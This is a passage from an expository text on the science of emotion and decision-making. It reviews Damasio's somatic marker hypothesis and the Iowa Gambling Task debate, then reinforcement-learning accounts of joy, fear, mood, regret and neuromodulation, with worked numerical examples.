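2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between this kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. Years later, another charming stranger offers her a partnership. She recalls relevant facts and imagines how the deal might go. At nearly the same time, the stored link reactivates the old bodily pattern.
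4. The pattern occurs together with the imagined deal and marks it as bad.
5. She rejects the offer at once, or at least leans against it, and spends her time on the remaining options.

The link is a compact kind of memory that needs to store only the means of producing the sick feeling again, because the body can re-enact a state on demand. Damasio argues that the patients still recall the facts but no longer re-enact the bodily state.

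A conscious marker works as an alarm or an incentive. A marker can also bias a decision without the person noticing, for instance by changing the release of dopamine, a chemical that affects many parts of the brain. Damasio adds that markers may strengthen attention and working memory, which would help people keep a distant outcome in mind long enough to reason about it.

Damasio describes two routes by which the old pattern can return. In the "body loop", the brain changes the heart, gut, skin or muscles, and the regions that sense the body detect the change. In the "as if body loop", the prefrontal cortex signals those regions directly, and they take on the pattern they would have had if the body had changed. He believes that the body loop came first in evolution and in each person's development, and that adults may use it less often than the "as if" loop.

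He gives an evolutionary reason for the body's part in reasoning. Animals already had a system that used pain, pleasure and the regulation of the body to steer them towards what keeps them alive and away from what harms them. Choosing a business partner also involves advantage and danger, though less directly, so he thinks evolution put the same system to use in such choices.

Damasio also predicted that the patients would still react to simple stimuli, such as a sudden noise, because the brain can handle those through a more direct pathway. He and his colleagues tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The patients responded normally to loud noises and to taking a deep breath. But unlike healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain, they did not respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters. This confirms that they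 had lost some emotional reactions, but not that their choices suffered as a result.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa invented a card game to study the choices themselves. Players get a loan of $2,000 in play money and try to make as much as they can by turning over cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, but the players don't know this in advance.

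| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gains $250 |

The two decks that pay more per card therefore lose money in the long run. In the first experiment, 44 healthy people tried all the decks and had gradually settled on C and D by about halfway through. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing mostly from A and B, lost their whole loan and had to borrow more.

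To test whether the patients were unusually attracted to rewards or indifferent to penalties, the researchers used a version of the game in which the penalties came up front and the rewards were unpredictable. The patients chose badly again, which neither idea easily explains. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences of any kind, because they had no markers for the outcomes they imagined.

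The team then measured skin conductance during the game. In the few seconds before drawing from a bad deck, healthy players began to show a response, and it grew as the game went on. They showed no comparable response before drawing from a good deck. The patients reacted normally to losing money, but they never developed a response before risky choices.

### Choosing well before knowing why

This result has two possible explanations. The bodily response might steer people away from the bad decks, as Damasio proposed, or people might work out which decks are bad and then feel nervous about drawing from them. To tell these apart, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) compared ten healthy people with six patients, tracking their choices, skin responses and knowledge together. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards,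 and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it.

By about card 10, the healthy players had usually met their first penalties but said they had no idea what was going on. By about card 50, they had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. According to the researchers, their larger skin responses before bad choices and their preference for good decks had both begun before the hunch. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why A and B were riskier. The other three never could but still played well, while several patients who worked out the game kept choosing badly.

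The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them. But the groups were small, and neither the preference for good decks nor the difference in skin responses was statistically significant early in the game.

### What the players knew

The experiment also relied on two very general questions. People often leave things out when answering such questions, especially if they aren't sure. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore repeated the game with 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They asked 20 the original questions and gave the other 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game.

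The questionnaire had players rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one deck they would choose if they had to stick with it. Players also estimated how much each deck paid, how many penalties to expect in ten cards, and how large the average penalty was. Maia and McClelland could use these last three answers to calculate what a player ought to expect. If someone said that deck A paid $100 a card and had five penalties in ten cards averaging $250, the expected result would be 100 − 0.5 × 250, a loss of $25 a card.

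They also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far, because players can only go by the cards they have seen.

Whenever Maia and McClelland asked, most players could identify one of their best decks, and they tended to know this more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly all the players who were choosing well could also give estimates that justified the choice. Only two preferred a good deck without any numbers to support it. One seems to have been playing at random, and the other gave sensible reasons in words. Students who answered the original questions showed much the same pattern as the Iowa players, so the new result probably comes from the better questions and not from unusually perceptive students.

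Damasio had reported that even people with excellent memories could not work out the net gain or loss from each deck. That is compatible with the new finding, because a player needs only a rough idea of which deck is better.

Maia and McClelland did not claim to have ruled out unconscious biases. Players might use one process to answer questions and another to choose a deck. They also noted that the game makes conscious reasoning easy, because players can take their time, see every result as a number, and track penalties that vary little within each deck. Still, the finding removes the main reason for thinking that a bodily signal precedes conscious knowledge.

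In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that this was never the central point. Their theory is that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people act on what they know. The best evidence for that is the patients who understood the game and still lost, and Maia and McClelland had not tested any patients. Bechara and colleagues also asked why those patients lacked skin responses if such responses simply reflect conscious knowledge.

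Damasio had always allowed for conscious markers. But in 1996 he rejected the explanation that players first work out the decks and then get nervous, partly because the skin responses seemed to come long before any knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2005) reanalysed their data and found that by card 50 at least 80% of their players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa team had found no statistically significant difference in skin responses before that point. In the patients, the damage might have cut the path from knowledge to both action and sweating, in which case the missing sweat would not have caused the bad choices.

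### The bad decks start out better

The order of the cards is another possible explanation for the patients' failure. Deck B pays $100 a card until about the ninth card, when the $1,250 penalty arrives. By then, a player who has drawn only from that deck is at least $800 ahead. To do well, players have to learn that the $100 decks are good and then unlearn it, which psychologists call reversal learning.

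People with this kind of damage are bad at reversal learning in much simpler tasks. In one that Maia and McClelland describe, patients earned points by touching one pattern on a screen and leaving another alone. When the experimenters switched which pattern earned points, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept responding as before. This looks a lot like the behavior of the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

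The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the idea directly by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people overall. This is the strongest result against Damasio's account of the game, under which the patients should still have done badly, because the long-run payoffs had not changed and the patients presumably still lacked markers.

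It also weakens the idea that the patients ignore the future. The penalty on a card comes as soon as the player turns it over, so even someone who cared only about the next card would have reason to avoid the bad decks.

Bechara and colleagues answered that reversal requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They added that their patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner. Other evidence also suggests that reversal isn't the whole explanation. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes an experiment in which people with schizophrenia played the first 100 cards as well as healthy people. When the experimenters then changed which decks were good, the patients with the most severe withdrawal and apathy did little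 better than chance. Someone can apparently do well at the original game despite poor reversal learning.

### How much the skin response predicts

Damasio's account also requires the bodily signal to distinguish good options from bad ones, and skin conductance may not do this. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results, so people might sweat because they are uncertain. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied more. Players then had larger skin responses before choosing the good decks, and chose those decks more often.

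The Iowa team suggested that the response in this case was a positive marker. That is possible, but a rise in sweating could then mean either "take this" or "avoid this". The brain would need some other bodily signal to tell them apart, and Maia and McClelland point out that nobody had identified one.

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined the evidence from healthy people. The search turned up only 20 studies of the game that had recorded bodily responses, with 1,364 participants in all. In the 15 that measured the response before the choice, people with stronger anticipatory responses did somewhat better. The correlation was 0.22, so the responses account for about 5% of the differences in performance. In the eight studies that compared good decks with bad ones, the effect was only 0.10.

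Simonovic and colleagues interpret these results as support for Damasio, but they think publication bias is likely. Journals are more willing to publish studies that find an effect, so the real effect may be smaller. A correlation also can't show whether the sweating helps people choose well or whether people who understand the game sweat more.

In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured skin responses and knowledge in the same players. Most players learned which decks were best in the long run at around the time the Iowa team reported, so Maia and McClelland's questions may not have changed that timing much. But the players' improvement followed their knowledge, not any difference in skin response between the decks.

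Wright and Rakow tried a simpler game with two "money machines", each of which added or subtracted ten points a turn. One always had a 50% chance of winning, while the other had a 70% chance for the first 40 turns and then dropped to 30% without warning. In a second, longer study, which machine was better changed twice. Players found the better machine and adjusted after each change, though not as well as they had learned at the start. Their skin responses before choosing did not reliably predict good choices in either study.

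Each of these studies had only 36 participants, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the meta-analysis. Wright and Rakow call for much larger samples. If the skin response guides people's choices at all, it probably contributes very little in games like these.

### Does the signal have to go through the body?

A more direct test is to study people whose brains get less information from their bodies, who should choose badly if the body loop matters. A 2006 critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence found too little evidence that feedback from the body causes good performance. People with high spinal cord injuries, who lose much of that feedback, did about as well at the gambling task as uninjured people. So did people with pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that destroys the nerves controlling heartbeat and sweating.

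Neither group settles the question. A spinal injury leaves the vagus nerve intact, which carries a good deal of information from the heart and gut to the brain. Damasio can also say that these people use the as-if loop, which doesn't need the body to change. But this defence makes his theory much harder to test, because if a marker can occur with no change in the body, finding no change in the skin or heart is no evidence against it.

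Brain anatomy suggests a simpler route than one through the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal learning. Maia and McClelland cite the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who argues that sending a signal through the body and reading it back would be noisy and inefficient when the brain could use the direct connection. They also cite experiments on the amygdala, a region involved in fear, in which damage to one part affected automatic bodily responses and damage to another affected the control of learned actions. If bodily responses guided those actions, damage to the first part should have disrupted the actions too.

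Damasio's hypothesis therefore combines two claims that need separate evidence. One, which both sides of the dispute can accept, is that people learn quick valuations of their options and that these guide choice, sometimes against what they know. A patient who can say which deck is bad and still draws from it shows that knowledge doesn't control choice by itself. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) gives a similar account without somatic markers. In Rolls's theory, the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region damaged in Damasio's patients, learns how rewarding things are, and a neighbouring region learns which actions obtain them. Unless the action has become a habit, an animal that has eaten its fill of a food immediately stops working for it, because the food has lost its value.

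These valuations don't always improve decisions. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks the patients do better than healthy people, presumably because they lack misleading emotional reactions.

Damasio also claims that the valuations have to take the form of bodily states, real or simulated, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Even on his account, the body need not respond at the moment of choice, although the brain must first have learned its markers from bodily states. A program can do the pruning he describes by storing an estimate of how well each option has turned out and using it to discard most options before planning. In reinforcement learning, that estimate is called the option's value, and the program can learn it from rewards without a body.

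## How prediction errors and moods steer learning

The reward prediction error that corrects such estimates may itself function partly as an emotion. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens proposes that a positive error, like the mining robot's in the northern valley, works like joy and a negative one like distress. Value resembles hope when positive and fear when negative, because hope anticipates a gain and fear a loss.

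If so, any agent that learns from rewards would already contain a model of emotion, and nobody would have to design one. Broekens adds that people would find a robot's fear easier to understand if it came from the robot's own learning, even if the fear did nothing to help the robot. *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions* (Jacobs, 2013), a thesis he supervised, also starts from the overlap between emotions and reinforcement learning. Both influence which action comes next, and both give feedback on whether a situation is desirable.

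### Joy that fades, and fear on a ledge

Joy and the prediction error both depend on what the agent expected, and both fade with repetition. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 expects nothing at first, then finds 10 points in the same place every day. Its error is 10 on the first day, 8 on the second, 6.4 on the third, and about 1.3 on the tenth. People respond in much the same way to a joke they keep hearing. Dopamine activity also correlates with both prediction errors and euphoria. Given these similarities, Broekens treats the idea that joy equals the error as a hypothesis to test.

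Value is a poorer model of fear. Suppose a robot has to cross an icy ledge, with a 90% chance of getting across and gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of slipping and losing 20. The value of standing at the ledge is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Because this is positive, the simple mapping implies that the robot is hopeful and not at all afraid, whereas a person there would probably feel some of both.

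The number 7 doesn't capture uncertainty. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* gives the example of Lucia, who is waiting for a train that she wants to be on time. She is happy if she is sure it is on time and hopeful if she isn't sure. She feels fear when she is unsure about something she doesn't want.

Broekens and his co-workers imitated hope and fear better with agents that learned to walk along a slippery cliff and used a model of their world to predict their future errors. On the icy ledge, a safe crossing would be 3 points better than expected and a slip would be 27 points worse. Multiplied by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, both come to 2.7, so the robot has equal amounts of hope and fear. With this weighting, the two always balance if the value estimate is accurate, because the better and worse outcomes then cancel out on average. For fear to outweigh hope, the model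 has to give bad outcomes more weight or include only the worst of them.

Each safe crossing should lower the robot's estimate of the chance of slipping, and its fear should fall too. Broekens wants any model of fear to show this pattern, with some fear on every crossing but less after each success. He also wants emotions to appear in the same order as in babies, who show distress and pleasure in their first months, joy and sadness by three months, and fear usually at seven or eight months. A learning agent has prediction errors from its first step, but it can't anticipate a loss until it has learned something about where losses occur.

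### Emotions sorted by what they evaluate

Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as computations*, cover more emotions than Broekens does. They review work on the causes and effects of emotions and conclude that emotions carry out three kinds of computation, which evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects. They give each pair of emotions its own job:

| What the agent is doing | Positive | Negative |
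|---|---|---|
| Evaluating an outcome | Pleasure | Pain |
| Learning to predict outcomes | Happiness | Sadness |
| Judging its own actions | Contentment | Frustration |
| Judging other people's actions | Gratitude | Anger |
| Planning for an uncertain outcome | Desire and hope | Fear and anxiety |

Suppose a woman orders fish at a restaurant she has never visited before. The taste gives her pleasure. The meal is better than she expected, which makes her happy and raises her expectations of the place. She is content with her choice and grateful to the waiter who suggested it. When she later tries to book a table for her birthday and the restaurant puts her on a waiting list, she hopes a table will open up.

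Unlike Broekens's mapping, the scheme separates pleasure from happiness. People still enjoy a favourite meal that tastes exactly as expected, even though it produces no prediction error. The scheme also includes anger, which Broekens sets aside for now because an ordinary learning agent has no concept of someone else being responsible for what happens to it.

*Affect, Learning, and Choice* (Parr, 2026) reports classical conditioning experiments, in which people learn that one event predicts another, that tested whether feelings track value or prediction error. The experiments gave initial evidence that how good or bad people feel corresponds to the value of what is in front of them, relative to some reference point, and not to how strongly it reinforces what they have learned. This counts against the simple claim that joy is the prediction error. It is easier to reconcile with Emanuel and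 Eldar, who would call the feeling pleasure.

### An equation for happiness

The neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and his colleagues measured how people feel from moment to moment in a study that Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, describe. Players repeatedly chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers then looked for an equation that predicted the ratings:

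*Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ*

Each sum runs over all the trials from the first to the current one, *t*.

- *w₀* is the player's baseline happiness.
- *CRⱼ* is the certain reward on trial *j*, if the player took it.
- *EVⱼ* is the expected value of the gamble on trial *j*, if the player chose to gamble.
- *RPEⱼ* is the reward prediction error, the result of that gamble minus its expected value.
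- *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are weights that measure how much each kind of event affects the player.
- *γ* is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older trials count for less.

Suppose a player has a baseline happiness of 50 on a scale of 100, a forgetting factor of 0.6, and weights of 0.3 for expected value and 0.5 for prediction errors. She accepts a gamble with an even chance of winning $10 or nothing, which has an expected value of $5. She wins, so her prediction error is +5 and her happiness rises by 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 points. One trial later the win adds 2.4 points, and after ten trials it adds about 0.02, although she still has the $10.

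If the gamble had offered an 80% chance of the same $10, its expected value would have been $8 and her prediction error only +2. Winning would then have raised her happiness by 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.4 points. The same prize raises her happiness less when she had more reason to expect it, as long as the weight on errors is larger than the weight on expected value. If the weights were equal, her expectations would cancel out and only the result would matter.

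In the real data, the weight on errors was larger. Happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on how much money the player had accumulated. The equation held in three laboratory experiments and in a smartphone version with 18,420 participants. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons, rose with prediction errors and predicted the happiness ratings that followed.

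*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* tested the equation again with an added term for gradual change over time, because people's mood tends to sink during such experiments and prediction errors don't explain the decline. The equation accounted for an average of 64% to 69% of the variation in a person's ratings in one laboratory group and two online groups, and 47% in a clinical group. Prediction errors again had a larger weight than expected value.

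These studies measure happiness ratings over minutes, in games with small sums of money. They are good evidence that surprise affects how people feel during a game, but weaker evidence about a low mood that lasts a week. They also don't show what the feeling is for, since the equation would fit just as well if happiness were a side effect of learning.

### What a good mood does to the next reward

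If mood plays a role in learning, it must change what people learn. Eran Eldar and Yael Niv (2015) tested this with two slot-machine games and a wheel of fortune. Participants learned by trial and error which machines in the first game paid best. They spun the wheel once and won or lost $7. They then played the second game, with new machines that paid out about as often as the first set. Finally, they chose between machines from the two games.

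People who had won $7 on the wheel preferred the machines they played afterwards, and people who had lost $7 preferred the machines they had played before, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the machines. Apparently, the same payout seemed better to the winners and worse to the losers, and this affected what they learned about each machine. The striatum's response to rewards shifted in the same direction, though the scans covered only 13 people in each group.

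All of these effects appeared in participants who had separately reported high emotional instability. The experiment therefore shows that mood can have these effects in some people, but it is weak evidence for a mechanism that everybody shares.

Eldar and Niv described the effect with a formula, given in *Navigating Uncertainty*. The perceived reward is the real reward multiplied by a constant raised to the power of the current mood, where mood lies between −1 and 1. If the constant is 1.5, a payout of 10 seems like 12.2 in a fairly good mood of 0.5 and like 8.2 in a bad mood of −0.5. If the constant is 1, mood makes no difference. If it is below 1, the effect reverses and a good mood makes rewards seem smaller.

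Researchers have had trouble estimating from people's ratings how much mood affects the way they perceive outcomes. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, simulated 200 people whose mood affected their perception by a known amount, then tried to recover that amount from the simulated ratings. Even with perfectly accurate ratings, the correlation between the true and recovered values was modest, and it fell below 0.40 with a realistic amount of noise. When 163 healthy volunteers did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart, their baseline mood and the weight of accumulated feedback were fairly stable. The effect of outcomes on mood therefore has much better support than the effect of mood on how people perceive outcomes.

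### Mood as momentum

Eldar and colleagues argue that liking a slot machine because of earlier luck elsewhere, though it seems irrational, reflects a bias that is useful in nature, where sources of reward tend to change together. Rain or sunshine may make every fruit tree in a valley more productive at the same time. An animal that notices a run of pleasant surprises can then raise its expectations faster than one that updates its estimate for each tree separately.

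They start from the ordinary learning rule, with *v* for the estimate for a tree, *r* for the reward and *η* for the learning rate:

*new v = v + η (r − v)*

Mood, *m*, is a running average of recent prediction errors. It moves towards each new error at its own learning rate, *η′*:

*new m = m + η′ ((r − v) − m)*

The animal then adds a bonus to each reward in proportion to its mood, with a scaling factor *f*:

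*new v = v + η (f m + r − v)*

Suppose an animal expects one fruit from each of five trees, and every tree now yields two. Both learning rates are 0.2, the scaling factor is 1, and mood starts at zero. Without mood, the animal raises its estimate for every tree to 1.20. With mood, it goes through the following steps.

1. At the first tree, mood is still zero, so the estimate rises to 1.20. The surprise of one extra fruit lifts mood to 0.20.
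2. At the second tree, two fruits seem like 2.20. The estimate rises to 1 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1.24, and mood rises to 0.36.
3. At the third tree, the fruit seems like 2.36, and the estimate rises to 1.27. Mood is now 0.49.
4. At the fourth tree, the estimate rises to 1.30 and mood to 0.59.
5. At the fifth tree, the estimate rises to 1.32.

The animal has still not caught up with the true figure of 2, but its correction for the last tree is more than 50% larger than it would have been without mood. It only had to track one extra number, and it did not need to understand rainfall. A more exact method would work out how many general factors affect the trees and which trees each one affects, but the animal may not be able to do that. Mood is therefore a plausible shortcut for a bounded agent.

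The shortcut causes errors when the trees are independent. If only the first tree had improved, the animal would still arrive at the second in a mood of 0.20 and raise its estimate there to 1.04, although that tree hadn't changed. Its estimates for the other three would also be 2% to 3% too high. Whether mood helps therefore depends on how often rewards change together. Eldar and colleagues think they usually do, since success in gaining skills, possessions, status or mates often comes with success in the others too.

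Mood can also help with a single source of reward that changes steadily. In early spring, each visit to a tree yields a little more than the last. An ordinary learner lags behind because it corrects its estimate only after the reward has changed. A good mood raises the estimate a bit further each time, which reduces the lag. As winter approaches and yields fall, a bad mood lowers the estimate further, so the animal can prepare sooner.

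### When the loop runs away

A helpful mood lasts only until expectations have adjusted. The mechanism can fail in at least two ways, which Eldar and colleagues connect with depression and bipolar disorder.

One failure starts when a person learns more slowly from bad outcomes than from good ones. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 5. Someone who learns at a rate of 0.2 from pleasant surprises and 0.1 from unpleasant ones will settle on an estimate of about 6.7. They are then disappointed by an average of 1.7 per play, and their mood stays low. This leads to the odd prediction that excessive optimism can cause persistent sadness. Eldar and colleagues point to low serotonin function, which studies have linked with poor learning from bad outcomes, depression, and risk-taking.

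The other failure is a feedback loop between mood and perception. A good mood makes outcomes seem better than they are, and the resulting pleasant surprises improve the mood further. Expectations also rise until they catch up with the inflated perception. Ordinary outcomes then look disappointing, mood falls, and the same process runs in the other direction.

The equations can produce mood swings if mood responds to the surprise the agent perceives, including the bonus. Suppose a forager correctly expects a tree to yield 10 fruits every time, and luck elsewhere lifts its mood to 1. Both learning rates are 0.2, and the scaling factor is 1.8. The forager's mood climbs to about 1.35 by the fourth visit, and its estimate of the tree reaches 11.8 by the eighth. The same 10 fruits now seem disappointing, and by the twelfth visit its mood is below zero. Its mood sinks to about −1.35 and then recovers,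 completing a cycle about every 31 visits. The swings never die out, even though the tree's yield stays the same.

With a scaling factor of 1, the effect of the same piece of luck fades, and mood is within a tenth of a point of zero after 30 visits. The scaling factor needed to keep mood swinging also depends on how fast the forager learns. If its learning rate for the tree is 0.05 instead of 0.2, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Slow learning and a strong bias both make mood less stable, as Eldar and colleagues suggest.

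Moningka and Mason (2024), in *Misperceiving Momentum*, tested for the loop in 21 people with bipolar disorder who were not in a major mood episode and 21 matched volunteers. Participants bet on a roulette wheel with a 25% or 75% chance of winning £3 or £9. The researchers calculated the prediction error on each spin with and without the bias from recent results, and compared both versions with activity in the ventral striatum. In the patients, the biased errors explained activity that the ordinary errors did not, but they did not reliably do so in the matched volunteers.

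That result fits the theory, but the direct comparison between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075), so the study can't show that the patients differ from other people. Because their task involved no learning, Moningka and Mason used an average strength of bias from Eldar and Niv's participants instead of estimating it for each person. They had expected the connection between the striatum and the anterior insula, a region associated with mood, to be stronger in the patients, but it was weaker.

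A single number for mood also cannot easily describe patients who have symptoms of mania and depression at the same time. According to *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder*, early models placed mood on one scale from depression to mania, but most researchers now use two variables. Erdman and Eldar (2023), in *The computational psychopathology of emotion*, add two possible sources of excessive emotion to the feedback loop. People may misjudge how predictable their world is or how much control they have over it.

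### Regret and the advantage of an action

A prediction error compares a result with what the agent expected. People also compare a result with what they could have had. Suppose a woman chooses one of two boxes, expects to find $10 and finds $10, so her prediction error is zero. Then the host opens the other box, which contains $100. She now feels worse, even though she still has the $10 she expected.

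Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, revised the momentum theory to cover cases like this. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of the actions available in the same state, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each. If the woman was equally likely to pick either box, the average is $55 and the advantage of her choice is −$45, which corresponds to regret. If the other box had been empty, the average would have been $5 and the advantage +$5, which corresponds to relief.

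In their model, mood is a leaky sum of these advantages, meaning that each new one adds to the total and older ones fade. The prediction error after an action is a noisy estimate of that action's advantage, so the model includes the earlier theory as a special case.

The weighting by habit also explains why people tend to regret an accident more if it followed something they rarely do. Suppose a driver has two roads home. The one he takes today has a traffic jam and is worth 0, while the other would have been worth 10. If he takes today's road on nine days out of ten, his weighted average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the advantage of his choice is 0 − 1 = −1. If he takes it on only one day in ten, his average is 9 and the advantage is −9, so he would regret the same jam much more.

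Bennett and colleagues also proposed that mood speeds up learning about what to do, rather than correcting estimates of how rewarding things are, as in the momentum theory. They borrowed the idea from a standard method for training machine-learning systems, which adds part of the previous adjustments to each new one, so that adjustments in a consistent direction build up and random ones tend to cancel. The full method has to store a separate trend for every setting it adjusts. Mood is only one number, so the agent approximates the method by giving extra credit to whatever it is doing while things go well. This should work best when successive actions resemble each other.

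In simulations, agents with this kind of mood learned good actions faster, and the model reproduced the effects of surprise, forgone alternatives and unusual actions on how people feel. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that human moods work this way, since the model was meant to fit effects that psychologists had already found.

Newer evidence supports the comparison with forgone alternatives as part of the explanation. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, found that people's feelings during learning tasks were best predicted by a combination of the reward itself, the prediction error, and the comparison with what they might have received. They also found that people preferred options that had made them feel better, even after accounting for the options' monetary rewards. This is better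 evidence for a theory of emotion as a control signal than a correlation between money and mood, because the feeling predicts what people do next.

Carrillo and colleagues describe another model, from their own group, in which mood follows the net value of actions, the reward minus what it takes to get it. The theories disagree about what happens when life improves permanently. Suppose an animal moves to a valley where every tree yields twice as much for the same effort. On the momentum theory, its mood rises and then returns to normal as its expectations catch up. On the net-value theory, its mood stays high because the same effort keeps bringing more reward than before. On the advantage theory, its mood rises only when its choices turn out better than its usual ones. Eldar and colleagues mention that even lottery winners' happiness eventually returns to its earlier level, which fits the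 momentum theory best, though people may get used to money for other reasons.

### Chemicals that set how the brain learns

Mood in these models changes what the agent learns from a reward. A learning agent also has settings that control the learning itself, such as its learning rate, its discount factor and the amount of randomness in its choices. Engineers often adjust these by hand, but an animal has nobody to do that for it. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya (2002), in *Metalearning and Neuromodulation*, proposed that the brain uses four chemicals for the purpose, each of which acts on many regions at once:

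- Dopamine carries the reward prediction error.
- Serotonin sets the discount factor, which determines how much the animal cares about later rewards.
- Noradrenaline sets how random its choices are.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate.

Changing such a setting can reverse a decision even when the animal's information stays the same. Suppose an animal can have a reward of 2 now or 10 in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 5.9 today, so the animal should wait. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only 0.3, so the animal should take the 2. In line with Doya's proposal, his laboratory later found that mice waited longer for food when the researchers stimulated their serotonin neurons.

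The best learning rate depends on whether rewards undergo lasting changes or only vary at random. If a reward jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, a learner with a rate of 0.5 raises its estimate to 9.7 after five tries, while one with a rate of 0.1 reaches only 4.1. But if the reward varies at random around a fixed average, the fast learner's estimate keeps shifting in response to noise. An agent that doesn't know which situation it is in needs some way to adjust its rate.

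Doya proposed a theory of learning, not of emotion, but it gives a concrete form to the idea of a control signal. A chemical that sets a learning rate carries no information about particular objects such as snakes or fruit, much like the signal in Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory that switches the whole system into a new mode. Assigning one chemical to each setting is probably too simple, though. Studies linking low serotonin to poor learning from bad outcomes suggest that serotonin does more than set the discount factor.

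Broekens lists three ways an emotion or mood could influence an agent's choices. It could change the values of particular actions, settings such as the randomness of choice, or the intrinsic reward that the agent learns from. In other work, this intrinsic reward includes a bonus for novelty or a reward function found by a search program. Broekens thinks researchers have rarely justified choosing one of these three ways over another. He has worked on mood as a setting himself. *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* describes his measure of well-being, which compares recent rewards with longer-term rewards. An agent doing well by this measure sticks with what it knows, and one whose circumstances have changed tries something else.

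### Would every learning program have emotions?

If joy is a positive prediction error, then a program that learns which of two advertisements gets more clicks has joy, at least in the functional sense. Many people would take this as proof that the theory is wrong, but some definitions of emotion come close to accepting that such a program has joy. Rolls defines emotions as states that are elicited by rewards and punishers and have particular functions, where a reward is anything an animal will work for. *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* derives what it calls "a full range of recognizable, functional emotions" from a learning agent's reward signals and predicted values.

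Broekens himself asks why anyone should call a particular signal an emotion, let alone fear. He illustrates the problem with control, one of the judgements in appraisal theories. A researcher could measure an agent's control by the difference in value between its current situation and the next one, which indicates how completely it has learned what its actions lead to. Another could use the difference in value between the best and worst next situations, which indicates how much choice it has. Both measures are plausible but can give different answers, and the mathematics does not determine which of them is control.

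His solution is to treat the label as a hypothesis that can be proved wrong. He thinks researchers should take from psychology a prediction about when an emotion appears and how it changes, build a task that ought to produce it, and check whether the signal behaves as predicted. For example, a candidate fear signal should weaken after repeated safe encounters. He also wants different laboratories to share tasks, because small differences in the set-up can change the results a lot.

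These tests would rule out some labels, but the advertising program would pass several of them. Its prediction error shrinks as it learns to predict the clicks, and its predictions fall when the clicks stop. Almost any system that learns by correcting its errors will do the same. Researchers therefore need to test what a signal does as well as how it rises and falls.

Broekens gives a reason for this too. A designer can use fear to adjust an agent's intrinsic reward or the randomness of its choices, which may serve the agent well on average over its lifetime. But this use of fear leaves out its immediate effect on an animal, which is to make it flee or freeze. Freezing also gives the animal time to take in more information, which is useful only in a world that keeps moving while the animal waits.

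By this standard, the advertising program has a quantity that resembles joy but no functional emotion, because its error only corrects one estimate. A forager with the momentum equations is a better candidate, because its mood sums up events at several trees and changes what it learns at the next one, whatever grows there. The two programs differ by about two lines of code. A critic could reasonably say that a mood requires more, such as effects on attention, on the choice of goals, or on how long the agent keeps trying.

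## How curiosity and boredom direct exploration and effort

Prediction errors and moods can guide an agent only once rewards have begun to arrive, and the first reward may be a long way off. Curiosity guides the agent until then. Boredom and mental fatigue, by contrast, seem to make an agent less willing to continue what it is doing.

### Why task reward alone is not enough

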